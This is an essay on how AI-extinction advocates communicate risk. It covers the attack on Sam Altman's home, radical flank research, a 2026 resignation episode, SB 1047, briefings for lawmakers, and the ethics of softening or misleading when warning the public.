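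Federal prosecutors have charged the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's home with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). He also faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that he pleaded not guilty in May and that a judge ordered him held until trial. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In July a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

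The suspect had apparently written a lot about extinction. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* quotes posts in which he called AI development "a race to the grave". Prosecutors say he was carrying a document that argued against AI, called for killing AI executives and listed names and addresses.

He had also spent time in forums run by groups that campaign against advanced AI. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and all other violence. It says he joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no role in the group. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. Fortune (2026) reports that he wrote on the server in December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Another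 group, Stop AI, says he asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when the group said yes. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) calls the attack "utterly indefensible".

San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the attack on Sam Altman should make the country reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). CNN's Clare Duffy reported in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's policy work, said some criticisms of AI weren't responsible and "do have consequences". Duffy also reported that Lehane's colleague Jason Wolfe publicly objected to suggestions that it was inappropriate for critics to express their concerns, though he viewed Lehane's remarks more favorably after reading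 them in full.

### Whether talk of extinction makes people violent

The argument that severe warnings encourage violence is that someone who believes a handful of executives are about to kill everyone, and that no government will stop them, might decide that killing an executive is the lesser evil. Very few people would go through with it, but a warning can reach a very large audience. Fortune reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. If a warning with that reach pushed one person in 50 million towards violence, there would be two attackers. A survey experiment with a few thousand participants couldn't detect such an effect, so the reassuring experiments on fear can't settle this question.

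Transformer replies that campaigners have warned for decades that climate change threatens civilisation, yet the danger to oil executives hasn't grown in proportion. If telling people about an existential threat reliably made them violent, there should have been many more attacks. This is a fair point, but climate change is slow, and millions of companies and billions of consumers cause it. An angry person may find it easier to blame a few famous men for superintelligence, especially after hearing that it could arrive within three years.

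Grievances other than fear of extinction can also motivate violence over AI. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone reportedly fired shots into the house of an Indianapolis city councilman and left a note reading "no data centers". People who celebrated the attack on Altman online compared the suspect to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of a health insurance company. Transformer reported that people in the AI safety community quickly condemned the attack, while much of the praise for it came from outside that community. An advocate who talks about data centres and billionaires instead of extinction may address an angrier audience.

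PauseAI argues that silence would be more dangerous than organised protest, because frightened people would then act alone, with nobody to urge restraint or suggest a peaceful alternative. PauseAI has an obvious interest in saying so, and the suspect had been on its server for two years. Still, the forums seem to have responded roughly as one would want, since one warned him about an ambiguous message and the other told him he couldn't discuss violence. We can't know how many other people have found a peaceful outlet there, such as a petition.

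A warning that comes with a remedy may also be safer. "They're going to kill us all and nobody will stop them" is dangerous to tell someone desperate, because it blames particular people and implies that lawful action is useless. An advocate can describe the danger just as fully and add that governments could prevent it, which gives the listener something lawful to work for. Advocates can also explain that violence wouldn't work, because another company would carry on and the public would have less sympathy for anyone who wanted to stop AI development.

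John Sherman's time at the Center for AI Safety shows the difference between describing a danger and recommending a response. In spring 2025, the center announced in *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* that he would make AI risk a "kitchen-table conversation". It parted ways with him just over two weeks after hiring him, after clips began to circulate of him saying on a podcast that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman told Transformer that he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

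Some people thought the center had given in to a pressure campaign. The forum user dirk, in *dirk's quick takes*, argued that Sherman hadn't called for violence, only predicted what the public would do if it understood the risk. Another user replied that a public speaker addresses everyone listening, including people who are unwell and may take a remark further than the speaker intended. The reply seems stronger to the extent that the remark adds nothing to the warning. Sherman could have said, without mentioning fire, that experts think AI might kill everybody and that the public should demand a halt.

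The Center for AI Safety had published the best-known AI extinction warning two years earlier, and it didn't withdraw it when Sherman left. It objected to what he told people to do about the danger. Advocates can avoid much of the risk by never saying anything like "burn them down", without softening the severity they state.

### Whether blunt groups make moderate ones look reasonable

Even if blunt warnings alienate some people, they might help other advocates. The sociologist Herbert Haines called this a radical flank effect. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), he studied donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and found that radical action had helped the moderates. A moderate group looks sensible beside one that seems extreme. But an extreme group could also hurt moderates by making the whole movement look unreasonable.

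*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports experiments in which 2,772 people heard about either the animal rights movement or the climate movement. Participants expressed more support for a moderate group when they also heard about a radical one, because the moderate group seemed less radical by comparison.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for the effect outside an experiment. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after the campaign, according to an early write-up, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive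 of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group (p = 0.004). The Climate Emergency Fund supports disruptive protest, so it has reason to favor this result. Its *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) reports that support rose overall from 50.4% to 53.7%, which it equates to about two million people.

The rise is small, and the survey had no comparison group that missed the protests. The United Nations also held its annual climate conference that month, which might have made people think better of environmental groups. The link with awareness of Just Stop Oil makes that explanation less likely, but people who follow the news closely would have noticed both the protests and the conference.

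Other experiments are less encouraging. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, people read about protesters who used tactics such as blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure. They became less supportive of the protesters and of climate policies such as a carbon tax, and less willing to join the movement. These declines were larger when the tactics were more extreme, and the moderate group gained no support. A study by Nylund and colleagues, described in Anthropocene Magazine (2025), asked 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain about peaceful rallies and about protests in which activists blockaded and spray-painted property. The extreme protests turned people against the activists, but the researchers found no sign that they reduced support for the wider cause.

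All of these studies are about what protesters do, whereas advocates who debate softening are arguing about what to say. Soares's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone is extreme, but he makes it in talks and books, which are not disruptive. Stop AI's members have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, which would be a radical tactic even if their posters mentioned only jobs.

Simpson and colleagues tested this distinction by varying the radical group's agenda as well as its tactics. They found that the tactics produced the effect, and that a group with a radical agenda and ordinary methods didn't make the moderates more popular. If this holds for AI, MIRI's talk of extinction won't do much to make a group that campaigns on job losses look reasonable, but it also shouldn't discredit that group the way an attack on someone's home might. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, worries about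 attacks having that effect. The sociologist Doug McAdam told CNN that the movement was gaining visibility and leverage even as people criticised its radical fringe.

Some advocates hope for a division of labour in which a few groups state the full danger and everyone else softens it. The radical flank effect supports this idea less than it seems to, because the evidence for the effect is about tactics and concerns support for a moderate group rather than for the radical group's demands. Support might grow for a group that wants annual safety reports without growing for a ban on superintelligence.

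## Telling different audiences different things

Instead of leaving blunt talk to other groups, an advocate could tell senators about extinction and everyone else about something milder. This is softening, because it changes the stated severity of the risk for the general audience. It can look like ordinary tact, since good speakers adapt to their listeners, but a speaker can choose different examples for each audience without changing the severity.

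Suppose an advocate talks to a nurse and a retired submarine officer. The nurse hears about hospitals that rely on AI so heavily that nobody on the ward can overrule it. The officer hears about an AI that copies itself onto military networks. The advocate tells both of them that there's a one-in-five chance that AI kills everyone. If they later compared notes, they would find that the advocate had given them different examples but the same estimate of the risk. If the advocate had told the nurse only that hospitals should be careful with AI, the nurse would learn from the officer that the advocate had left out the risk of everyone dying.

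The choice of example can itself make the risk sound less severe. The dinner guests who told an elected official that AI might help Iran make nuclear material chose a danger that a politician would grasp immediately, but that most of humanity would probably survive. They could have fixed this by adding a sentence about what they feared most. If older people respond more to messages about children, an advocate can mention their grandchildren without making the danger sound smaller.

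### Why the frank version gets out

Suppose an advocate speaks frankly at 50 private meetings, and each time there is a 2% chance that someone repeats the remarks in public. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. For a movement with hundreds of such speakers, a leak is close to certain.

The more severe message also tends to be the one that leaks. If an advocate who talks to parents about chatbots tells colleagues that everyone may die, a journalist would want to report that, but not the milder talk. The parents then hear the severe version anyway, probably from a stranger and without the remedy the advocate would have explained.

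Audiences overlap too. ControlAI says winning support in one country makes it slightly easier to win over lawmakers in the next. When it started work in Canada, Germany and the United States, it could say that dozens of British lawmakers had already recognised the risk of extinction. It would lose that advantage if it told German lawmakers only about job losses, because they could look up what the British lawmakers had signed.

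Advocates can also tell the same audience different things over time. In a comment on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares worries about advocates who talk to members of Congress only about AI-assisted biological weapons. He expects them to have less credibility when they come back a year later to say that everyone is on track to die, though nobody has measured how much less.

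### September 2026

AI researchers had openly discussed the odds of extinction for years before most people noticed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* cites earlier extinction estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk, as well as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a thread of seven posts on X. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes his complaint that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, where he had spent three years training models, was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Hubinger put the chance that AI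 kills all humans within a decade at over 10%.

*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) covers much of what happened around this exchange. Three other sources from 2026 describe how lawmakers responded: *'AI could kill all humans'* (BNN Bloomberg), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan), and *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman).

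| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8–9 September | Coxon resigns and Hubinger backs him |
| 10 September | Reuters reports that US lawmakers are calling for new rules |
| 11 September | President Trump says he has no concerns about extinction |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower gains in AI capability, and the heads of rival companies agree |
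| 15 September | The British government rejects a request from more than 70 MPs and peers to back a ban on superintelligence |
| 16 September | City AM reports that the UK parliament has invited Coxon to give evidence |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar formally unveil their bill |

By 13 September, according to paddo, the thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as the alignment researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Few warnings about AI can have reached so many people so quickly, though a view only means that the post appeared on someone's screen.

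It is harder to tell whether the thread changed what people believed. SmarterArticles concludes that the week "did move the numbers", but the polls were worded so differently that concern can seem to have risen or fallen depending on which figures are compared. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Just after the warnings, 63% told Public First, Politico's pollster, that they saw at least a moderate risk of this, which looks like a rise. But only 37% called the risk significant or destruction almost certain, which looks like a fall from 53%. The same 37% looks like a rise when compared with the early-summer poll that Jain described, in which 27% of voters thought extinction likely.

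Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, draws an even stronger conclusion from Public First's poll. The majority in the headline includes everyone who saw only a moderate risk, and many of them were probably not terrified.

Pollsters did ask one question the same way before and after the warnings. In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. That suggests the warnings didn't make people more negative about AI in general, but someone could find a chatbot useful every day and still expect a later system to kill them. YouGov measured the growth in liberals' concern about extinction starting from 2023, so one week in September can't explain all of it.

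Quinnipiac also found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. There is no comparable figure from August, so we can't tell whether people trusted the leaders less after learning how researchers talked about extinction. That comparison would be the most useful one for judging how much harm a gap between private and public talk does.

People wanted measures milder than a ban. In Public First's poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people but wanted to slow development, not stop it.

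SmarterArticles argues that the warnings changed beliefs but not behaviour, and that afterwards "nothing happened". Its main evidence is that only about 300 people marched in London and that Gallup's list of national worries didn't include AI. But the march was in February and Gallup's survey was in March, so neither can show how people reacted to a warning in September. Lawmakers did react within days, although some had started earlier. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) came out on the morning of 8 September, hours before Coxon's first post, and already described bills in the United States and Britain.

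The estimates people heard that week had been public for years, but Axios suggests that people were unfamiliar with how AI companies use such numbers. Inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a technology that nobody has built before. To everyone else, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

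The wording may have mattered more than the number. Amodei's 25% was more than twice the minimum Hubinger gave, but "really, really badly" is much vaguer than "kill all humans." However, Hubinger, unlike Amodei, was replying to a colleague who had just resigned in protest, so the wording may not explain the difference in attention.

Many people took Hubinger's post for either marketing, which AI companies had been accused of for years, or a public relations blunder. Calling it a blunder assumes that Hubinger was supposed to say something milder in public. The people who called it that apparently already thought that AI companies told insiders one thing and everyone else another, and they took the harsher version to be the insiders' view.

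The episode shows that one employee can close such a gap in an evening, whether or not anyone else is ready. It doesn't show that the gap upset people. Someone who hears for the first time that they may have a one-in-ten chance of being killed by AI will be alarmed even if every researcher has always been candid. People also learned at the same time that Anthropic had no plan and was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon accused executives of toning down their language for the press, but Hinton and Hubinger had not softened anything. Much of the public may have missed the earlier warnings because AI seemed less important then.

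### What the failure of SB 1047 can show

Advocates can describe AI risk differently to a senator and a voter, but a bill gives everyone the same text. SB 1047 had to present one level of severity to legislators, companies, voters and the governor. Soares says it barely alluded to extinction.

Soares later explained that he had wanted a different bill, rather than nearly the same bill with the word "extinction" added. It would have named the danger that scientists and industry leaders had described and then tried to prevent it. He says the first drafts of the actual bill had "the faintest of teeth" and that the legislature soon removed those.

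Governor Gavin Newsom's veto convinced one of the drafters that the bill should have been slightly milder, and Soares that it should have been much blunter. Either view can explain the veto. The bill may have been slightly stronger than politicians would accept, or it may have given them no reason to think anything unusual was at stake.

An outcome favours one explanation over another only if it was more likely under that explanation. Suppose a veto was 60% likely whether the drafter or Soares was right. The veto would then give us no reason to favour either explanation. To learn something, we would have to see what happened to a blunter or milder bill in similar circumstances. Even then, a single governor's decision depends on a lot besides the wording.

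One critic in the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and asked which opponents would have switched to supporting it. AI companies and venture capitalists had lobbied against SB 1047 and would hardly have liked a stricter version. This seems right about the companies. Soares recalls that he too expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass, though he admits he may be remembering this too favorably. He thought it would improve the public conversation and matter more if it did pass.

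So the two sides partly disagree about what counts as success. Suppose a mild bill has a 50% chance of passing and would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, while a blunt one has a 5% chance of passing and would lower it by two points. On average, the blunt bill lowers the risk twice as much (0.1 points against 0.05), even though it will almost certainly fail. Someone who thinks annual safety reports would help a lot should prefer the mild bill. The critic thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, but not by nearly enough.

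### An official who was more worried than the advocates

The other guests at Soares's dinner, which he dates to late 2024, softened their warning for the elected official, who was already more alarmed than they sounded. The official feared that superintelligence could start to wipe everyone out "in as little as three years". The other guests told Soares afterwards that they were surprised, and he says they have been blunter in later meetings, to good effect.

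This account doesn't show that most officials are like this one. An official who accepts a dinner invitation from people worried about AI is probably unusually interested in it, since those who find the subject absurd would decline. Soares also chose which dinner to write about and can't share all the details, and he mentions the objection that politicians may just be saying what their supporters want to hear. His other account, in which the advocates bring up AI-assisted terrorists, refers to "dinners", so he may have seen this happen more than once. But readers can't tell how many dinners went differently.

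The anecdote does show that advocates can misjudge an audience, and a speaker who starts with the milder harm may never discover the mistake. The official could easily have nodded politely about Iran and changed the subject.

Officials also tell different audiences different things, like the members of Congress who praised Soares's book only in private. More of them speak openly now. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counts 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who have publicly taken catastrophic AI risk seriously. Claude, an AI, graded the politicians first, and Amram then checked the grades for nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members. "Catastrophic" covers more than extinction, so some of these politicians may be less worried than Soares's dinner companion.

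### Briefing lawmakers about extinction

ControlAI provides a larger record. Its *2025 Impact report* describes telling lawmakers "without mincing words" what is at stake. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, covers the first round of briefings in Britain, which ran until May 2025 and included members of both houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

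The forum user lgonza gives detailed figures for Britain in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) reports on a year of work in Canada by one ControlAI employee.

| Country | Briefings | Public supporters | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | More than 160 meetings | 125 | May 2026 |
| Canada | More than 200, with over 135 lawmakers | More than 40 | November 2026 |
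| United States | 18 members of Congress, plus staff at over 90 offices | Not reported | May 2026 |

ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports a total of more than 400 lawmakers across these countries and Germany, up from the 279 that ControlAI (2026) reported in March. About 48.5% of the British politicians who weren't supporters before their meeting later signed ControlAI's statement. A team of about three people who began without any parliamentary contacts couldn't have done this if blunt talk of extinction reliably made politicians think the speaker was a crank.

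But the statement is milder than the briefing. It notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction, says that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security", and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. A politician could sign it without thinking extinction likely or wanting to ban superintelligence. The 48.5% also leaves out everyone who ignored the invitation. More of them might have accepted an invitation to discuss children and chatbots.

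No one has compared these briefings with milder ones about AI. Instead, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns on other causes, such as climate change and a referendum on leaving the European Union, and found it among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians. Both writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. The referendum campaign signed up 87 MPs in about a year, whereas ControlAI had 93 members of both houses after 16 months. It also had famous backers and a public that already agreed with it, so the comparison can't show whether a milder warning about AI would have done better or worse.

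ControlAI plans to expand into the remaining G7 countries, where a fair test would be possible. Someone could randomly invite legislators to a briefing on either extinction or jobs, then ask all of them to support the same law. ControlAI would presumably refuse to give the jobs briefing, so another group would have to give it.

In Britain, ControlAI's subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which it estimates won 5 to 10 signatures directly, or roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Our advocate's fellow passengers might find that discouraging, but an email takes only a few minutes, and some may have helped to secure meetings.

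The signatures haven't yet led to a law. Two debates in the House of Lords followed the briefings, and in March 2026 Alex Sobel, an MP who supports the campaign, proposed giving ministers the power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Sobel also proposed the ban that the government rejected in September. The blunt message may have failed to persuade ministers, or they may hardly have heard it. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and roughly one with ControlAI.

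## When softening is dishonest

If a softened warning wins more supporters than a blunt one, it may do so by deceiving them. Our advocate, who thinks there's a 20% chance that AI kills everyone, could tell the stranger on the train that AI threatens jobs, and believe it. Whether that's dishonest depends on what the stranger will take it to mean, and how bad it is depends on why deceiving people is wrong.

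### Lying, misleading and leaving things out

Someone who lies says something they believe is false. According to *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, a statement is a lie if it is false, the speaker believes it is false and intends to deceive, and the speaker, by making it in that setting, assures listeners that it is true. An actor who announces on stage that the king is dead gives no such assurance, but an advocate who answers a question about their work does.

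*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) explains that lying requires a person to express something, so silence and omission aren't lies in this sense.

People can deceive each other without lying. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, says people deceive when they make a true but misleading statement or deliberately withhold information so that someone draws a false conclusion. Suppose a stranger asks an advocate, "What's the worst that could happen?" and the advocate answers, "A lot of people could lose their jobs." That's true, but the stranger will wrongly conclude that the advocate expects nothing worse. If they talk about football instead, the advocate withholds the same belief without misleading the stranger, who draws no conclusion about AI.

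Every speaker also has to leave things out, which misleads people when they take what remains for a fair summary. A leaflet called "Our concerns about AI" that lists four harms but not extinction would mislead its readers if extinction were its writers' main concern. A leaflet about hiring software could leave out extinction without misleading anyone.

Many people think it's better to mislead than to lie. According to a summary on PhilArchive, the philosophers Bernard Williams and Jennifer Saul consider this preference a mistake, and Holger Baumann defended it against them in 2015. Philosophers also disagree about the boundary between the two. PhilPapers' *Lying vs Misleading* notes that some of them, with some experimental support, think a person can lie by implying something false.

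If lying is wrong because it deliberately gives someone a false belief, the answer about jobs is as bad as a lie, because it leaves the stranger with the same false belief. The same is true if lying is wrong because of the harm it does, since either way a stranger who would have written to a senator about superintelligence doesn't write.

The difference between lying and misleading might matter if lying is wrong because it breaches trust. A liar vouches for something false, while someone who misleads vouches only for what they said, and the listener could have asked another question. But that's a weak excuse when the train stops in two minutes and the stranger doesn't know there's anything else to ask.

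Deception can also be wrong because it steers decisions that people should make for themselves. An advocate who gets a signature by hiding a fact that would have changed the signer's mind has manipulated the signer, even if every sentence on the petition is true and the cause is good.

### What someone who believes 20% can say

An advocate who believes that AI threatens jobs can honestly say so at a parliamentary hearing on employment. But the advocate misleads people by presenting job loss as their main worry when it isn't, or as the reason for a law they want for another purpose.

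An advocate who believes AI could cause human extinction can truthfully say that "AI could cause a catastrophe," since extinction is a catastrophe. But the advocate is misleading listeners if they chose the word because listeners will picture a stock-market crash. Using "catastrophe" to cover several terrible outcomes isn't misleading if the advocate explains that this is what they mean.

Suppose an advocate believes the chance of disaster is 20% and tells an audience "there's a small chance of disaster." Someone who plays Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver has about a 17% chance of dying, and hardly anyone would call that small. The advocate could defend the sentence afterwards because "small" is vague, but if they don't think 20% is small, they have said something they believe is false.

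An advocate who says "I think there's a one-in-five chance that AI kills everyone" is stating a belief. The words "I think" help make the statement honest, because nobody has measured this probability the way an insurer measures the risk of a house fire. Without those words, a listener might suppose that researchers had agreed on the number.

If the advocate says "everyone will die," they are saying something they don't believe, because they think there's an 80% chance that it won't happen. Saying it to alarm a listener is wrong in the same way as saying "a small chance" to keep a listener calm. For someone who puts the chance at 95%, though, the sentence is about as honest as a forecaster saying "it's going to rain" when they are 95% sure. "I expect everyone to die" would be slightly better, because it leaves room for the other 5%.

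| Statement | Speaker believes 1% | Speaker believes 20% | Speaker believes 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI threatens jobs." | Honest, unless offered as the worst danger | Misleading if offered as the main worry | Misleading if offered as the main worry |
| "AI could cause a catastrophe." | Honest but vague | Misleading if chosen so that people picture something milder | Misleading in almost any setting |
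| "There's a small chance of disaster." | Honest | False, or very nearly | False |
| "I think there's a one-in-five chance." | False, because it overstates | Honest | False, because it understates |
| "Everyone will die." | False | False | Honest |

An advocate who thinks there's a 20% chance that AI kills everyone can sometimes say something that sounds much more severe. Suppose they think there's a 25% chance that anyone builds superintelligence, because governments will probably step in, and an 80% chance that it kills everyone if it's built, which gives 20% overall (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2). This advocate can honestly say, "If anyone builds it, we'll probably all die." But a listener who assumes somebody will build it will think the advocate puts the risk at 80%, so the advocate should add that they expect governments to stop it from being built.

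### Arguments for some latitude

After the American heat wave of 1988, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a conflict between honesty and effectiveness. Newspapers and television had suddenly linked the greenhouse effect to drought and forest fires, often without saying how uncertain the link was. In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, Schneider (1988) wrote that he was pleased by the attention but feared that scientists would lose credibility if the next summer was cold and wet. He described a "double ethical bind" in which scientists were supposed to mention every doubt but had only 20 seconds in a television spot that might reach 50 million people.

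In a 1989 interview, Schneider said that scientists had to "offer up scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts, and that each had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest. He added, "I hope that means being both." Many AI advocates are tempted to understate risks rather than dramatize them, as Schneider was, but both approaches sacrifice some accuracy for influence.

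His critics usually left out that last sentence. In a 1996 reply in the American Physical Society's newsletter, Schneider complained that the economist Julian Simon had attributed to him a sentence about "stretching the truth" that he never said, and that even accurate quotations of the interview dropped its ending. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics quotes only the part about scary scenarios and takes it as a recommendation to distort the science. Schneider did say those words, but the shortened quotation misleads by selection because it gives readers the wrong idea of what he recommended.

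Schneider rejected the idea that the ends justify the means, and he wasn't asking for permission to exaggerate. He suggested metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, such as greenhouse gases loading the dice. He also wanted scientists to back up their short statements with detailed articles and books. Our advocate could compare the danger to Russian roulette and keep a fuller account on a website. But the website wouldn't excuse telling the stranger that there's a "small chance", because the stranger will probably never read it.

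*Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change* (Curry, 2011) transcribes a television discussion in which Schneider said it would be irresponsible to leave out either the better cases or the worst ones. He also said he wouldn't take a 10% risk with the planet's life-support system, and that he always told audiences this was his personal value judgement. Judith Curry, a climate scientist who often disagreed with him, thinks the double ethical bind arises only for scientists who try to influence policy. If she's right, AI advocates can't avoid it, because they try to influence policy.

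The philosopher Stephen John (2018) offers a more radical defence in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, arguing that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. He reasons that non-experts mostly rely on institutions to learn from experts, and that seeing how an institution reaches its conclusions may confuse them more than it informs them. Suppose a scientist on a climate panel gives a reporter the panel's agreed estimate of warming but privately expects more. The scientist isn't sharing their own belief, but the reporter learns what the panel concluded, which may be more useful.

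Likewise, an advocate speaking on behalf of a survey could report that the median researcher gave 5%, without mentioning their own estimate of 20%. But the stranger asked what the advocate does and why, so they need to know what the advocate believes. John also forbids "wishful speaking", which presumably means experts choosing what to tell people based on what they want them to believe. Saying "a small chance" to seem reasonable looks like a case of it.

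Other philosophers have criticized the argument even in the cases it fits best. Figdor (2023) says in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* that it looks weak given how journalists report science. In *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, Kelsall rejects John's position and calls him an "epistemic paternalist", someone who would manage what people know for their own good.

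Paternalism of this kind has a poor record in medicine. John's paper reminded Alfred Moore (2018) of a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Some doctors feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves, and some thought treatment was futile. Moore observes that experts' distrust of ordinary people matters at least as much as ordinary people's distrust of them.

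Still, the doctors were right that it's bad to distress people for no purpose. An advocate shouldn't describe the end of the world to a six-year-old, or press the subject on a passenger who is having a panic attack. But most adults can act on what they hear, by voting, writing to a senator or deciding what work to do. And even when distress would be useless, avoiding it seldom requires deception. An advocate can tell a stranger, "I work on a pretty grim problem with AI, and I'd rather not get into it on a train," which reveals very little but isn't misleading. If the stranger then asks to hear more, the advocate has less reason to hold back.

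Advocates are also free to work on smaller problems. Someone who volunteers for a diabetes charity doesn't deceive donors by not mentioning that they worry more about nuclear war. Our advocate may likewise campaign for safer chatbots because they care about teenagers, and needn't mention extinction in every leaflet. But if the campaign is a pretext for recruiting supporters for a ban on superintelligence, and the advocate would otherwise drop it, parents deserve to know that before they join.

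### What people at risk are entitled to hear

A surgeon has to tell a patient about the risks of an operation because the patient is the one who might die. AI companies haven't asked most people whether they accept a risk of extinction, and nobody can opt out of it. If the risk is real, everyone has a right to know about it, and the people creating it have the strongest duty to explain it.

The advocate isn't creating the risk, so their duty is more like that of a neighbour who smells gas. A neighbour who thinks there's a one-in-five chance of an explosion should say so, even though the gas company is at fault and the neighbour may be mistaken. Mentioning only a lesser concern, such as rising gas bills, wouldn't be enough.

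Advocates who ask for support also have a duty to explain their reasons honestly. Williams-Jones (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy*, argues that institutions that ask for trust owe people an honest justification for decisions made in their name. He sees openness as a way of respecting people as moral agents, who can understand reasons and cope with uncertainty. His argument applies fairly well to advocates too. A ban on superintelligence might delay new medicines and would restrict what people can build. Voters can't properly weigh these drawbacks against the risks if advocates have told them only about jobs.

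The public has a claim to hear the advocate's 20% estimate, even though it is an opinion, because the advocate has built a career on it and wants laws based on it. The public has no such claim to hear a passing thought. Once listeners have heard the estimate, they can give it as little weight as they like. They can also choose not to hear it, as some patients do with a diagnosis, but the advocate shouldn't make that choice for them.

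In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the AI company Conjecture, criticize people who privately thought all progress towards human-level AI should stop but publicly promoted milder rules because they wanted politicians to take them seriously. Leahy and Alfour say that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention and however it feels.

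One reader objected that hardly anyone uses the word "lie" so broadly, and that "mislead" would have been fairer. The reader also pointed out that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it's more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide that they would prefer $20. The same goes for an advocate who wants a ban on superintelligence but campaigns for safety testing.

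*On lies and liars*, a follow-up by one of the essay's authors, defends the broad definition. It counts anything as a lie if it predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes, including omissions, misdirection and even accidents. Counting accidents stretches the word a long way, but the important claim doesn't depend on the word, because people who have been misled are just as misinformed whether or not we call it lying.

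The follow-up allows that lying is sometimes right, for example to a murderer at the door who asks where a friend is hiding. Softening is different, though an advocate might see it as a similar small deception that could save eight billion lives. The murderer has no claim to the truth and would use it to kill someone. The stranger on the train is more like the friend, whose own life is in danger and who might act if they knew. The murderer's intentions are also clear, whereas the evidence that softening would save anyone is weak.

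Leahy and Alfour say that one should be honest even if honesty seems to increase the chance of doom. Their main argument is that honesty won't increase it, because lies have unexpected consequences and make it more acceptable for other people to lie. That may well be true, but it doesn't address what to do if honesty would increase the chance of doom. Someone who was certain that one misleading sentence would prevent extinction would have a strong reason to say it. Nobody knows that, though, and a person who feels certain of it should probably wonder whether the sentence is just easier to say than the truth.

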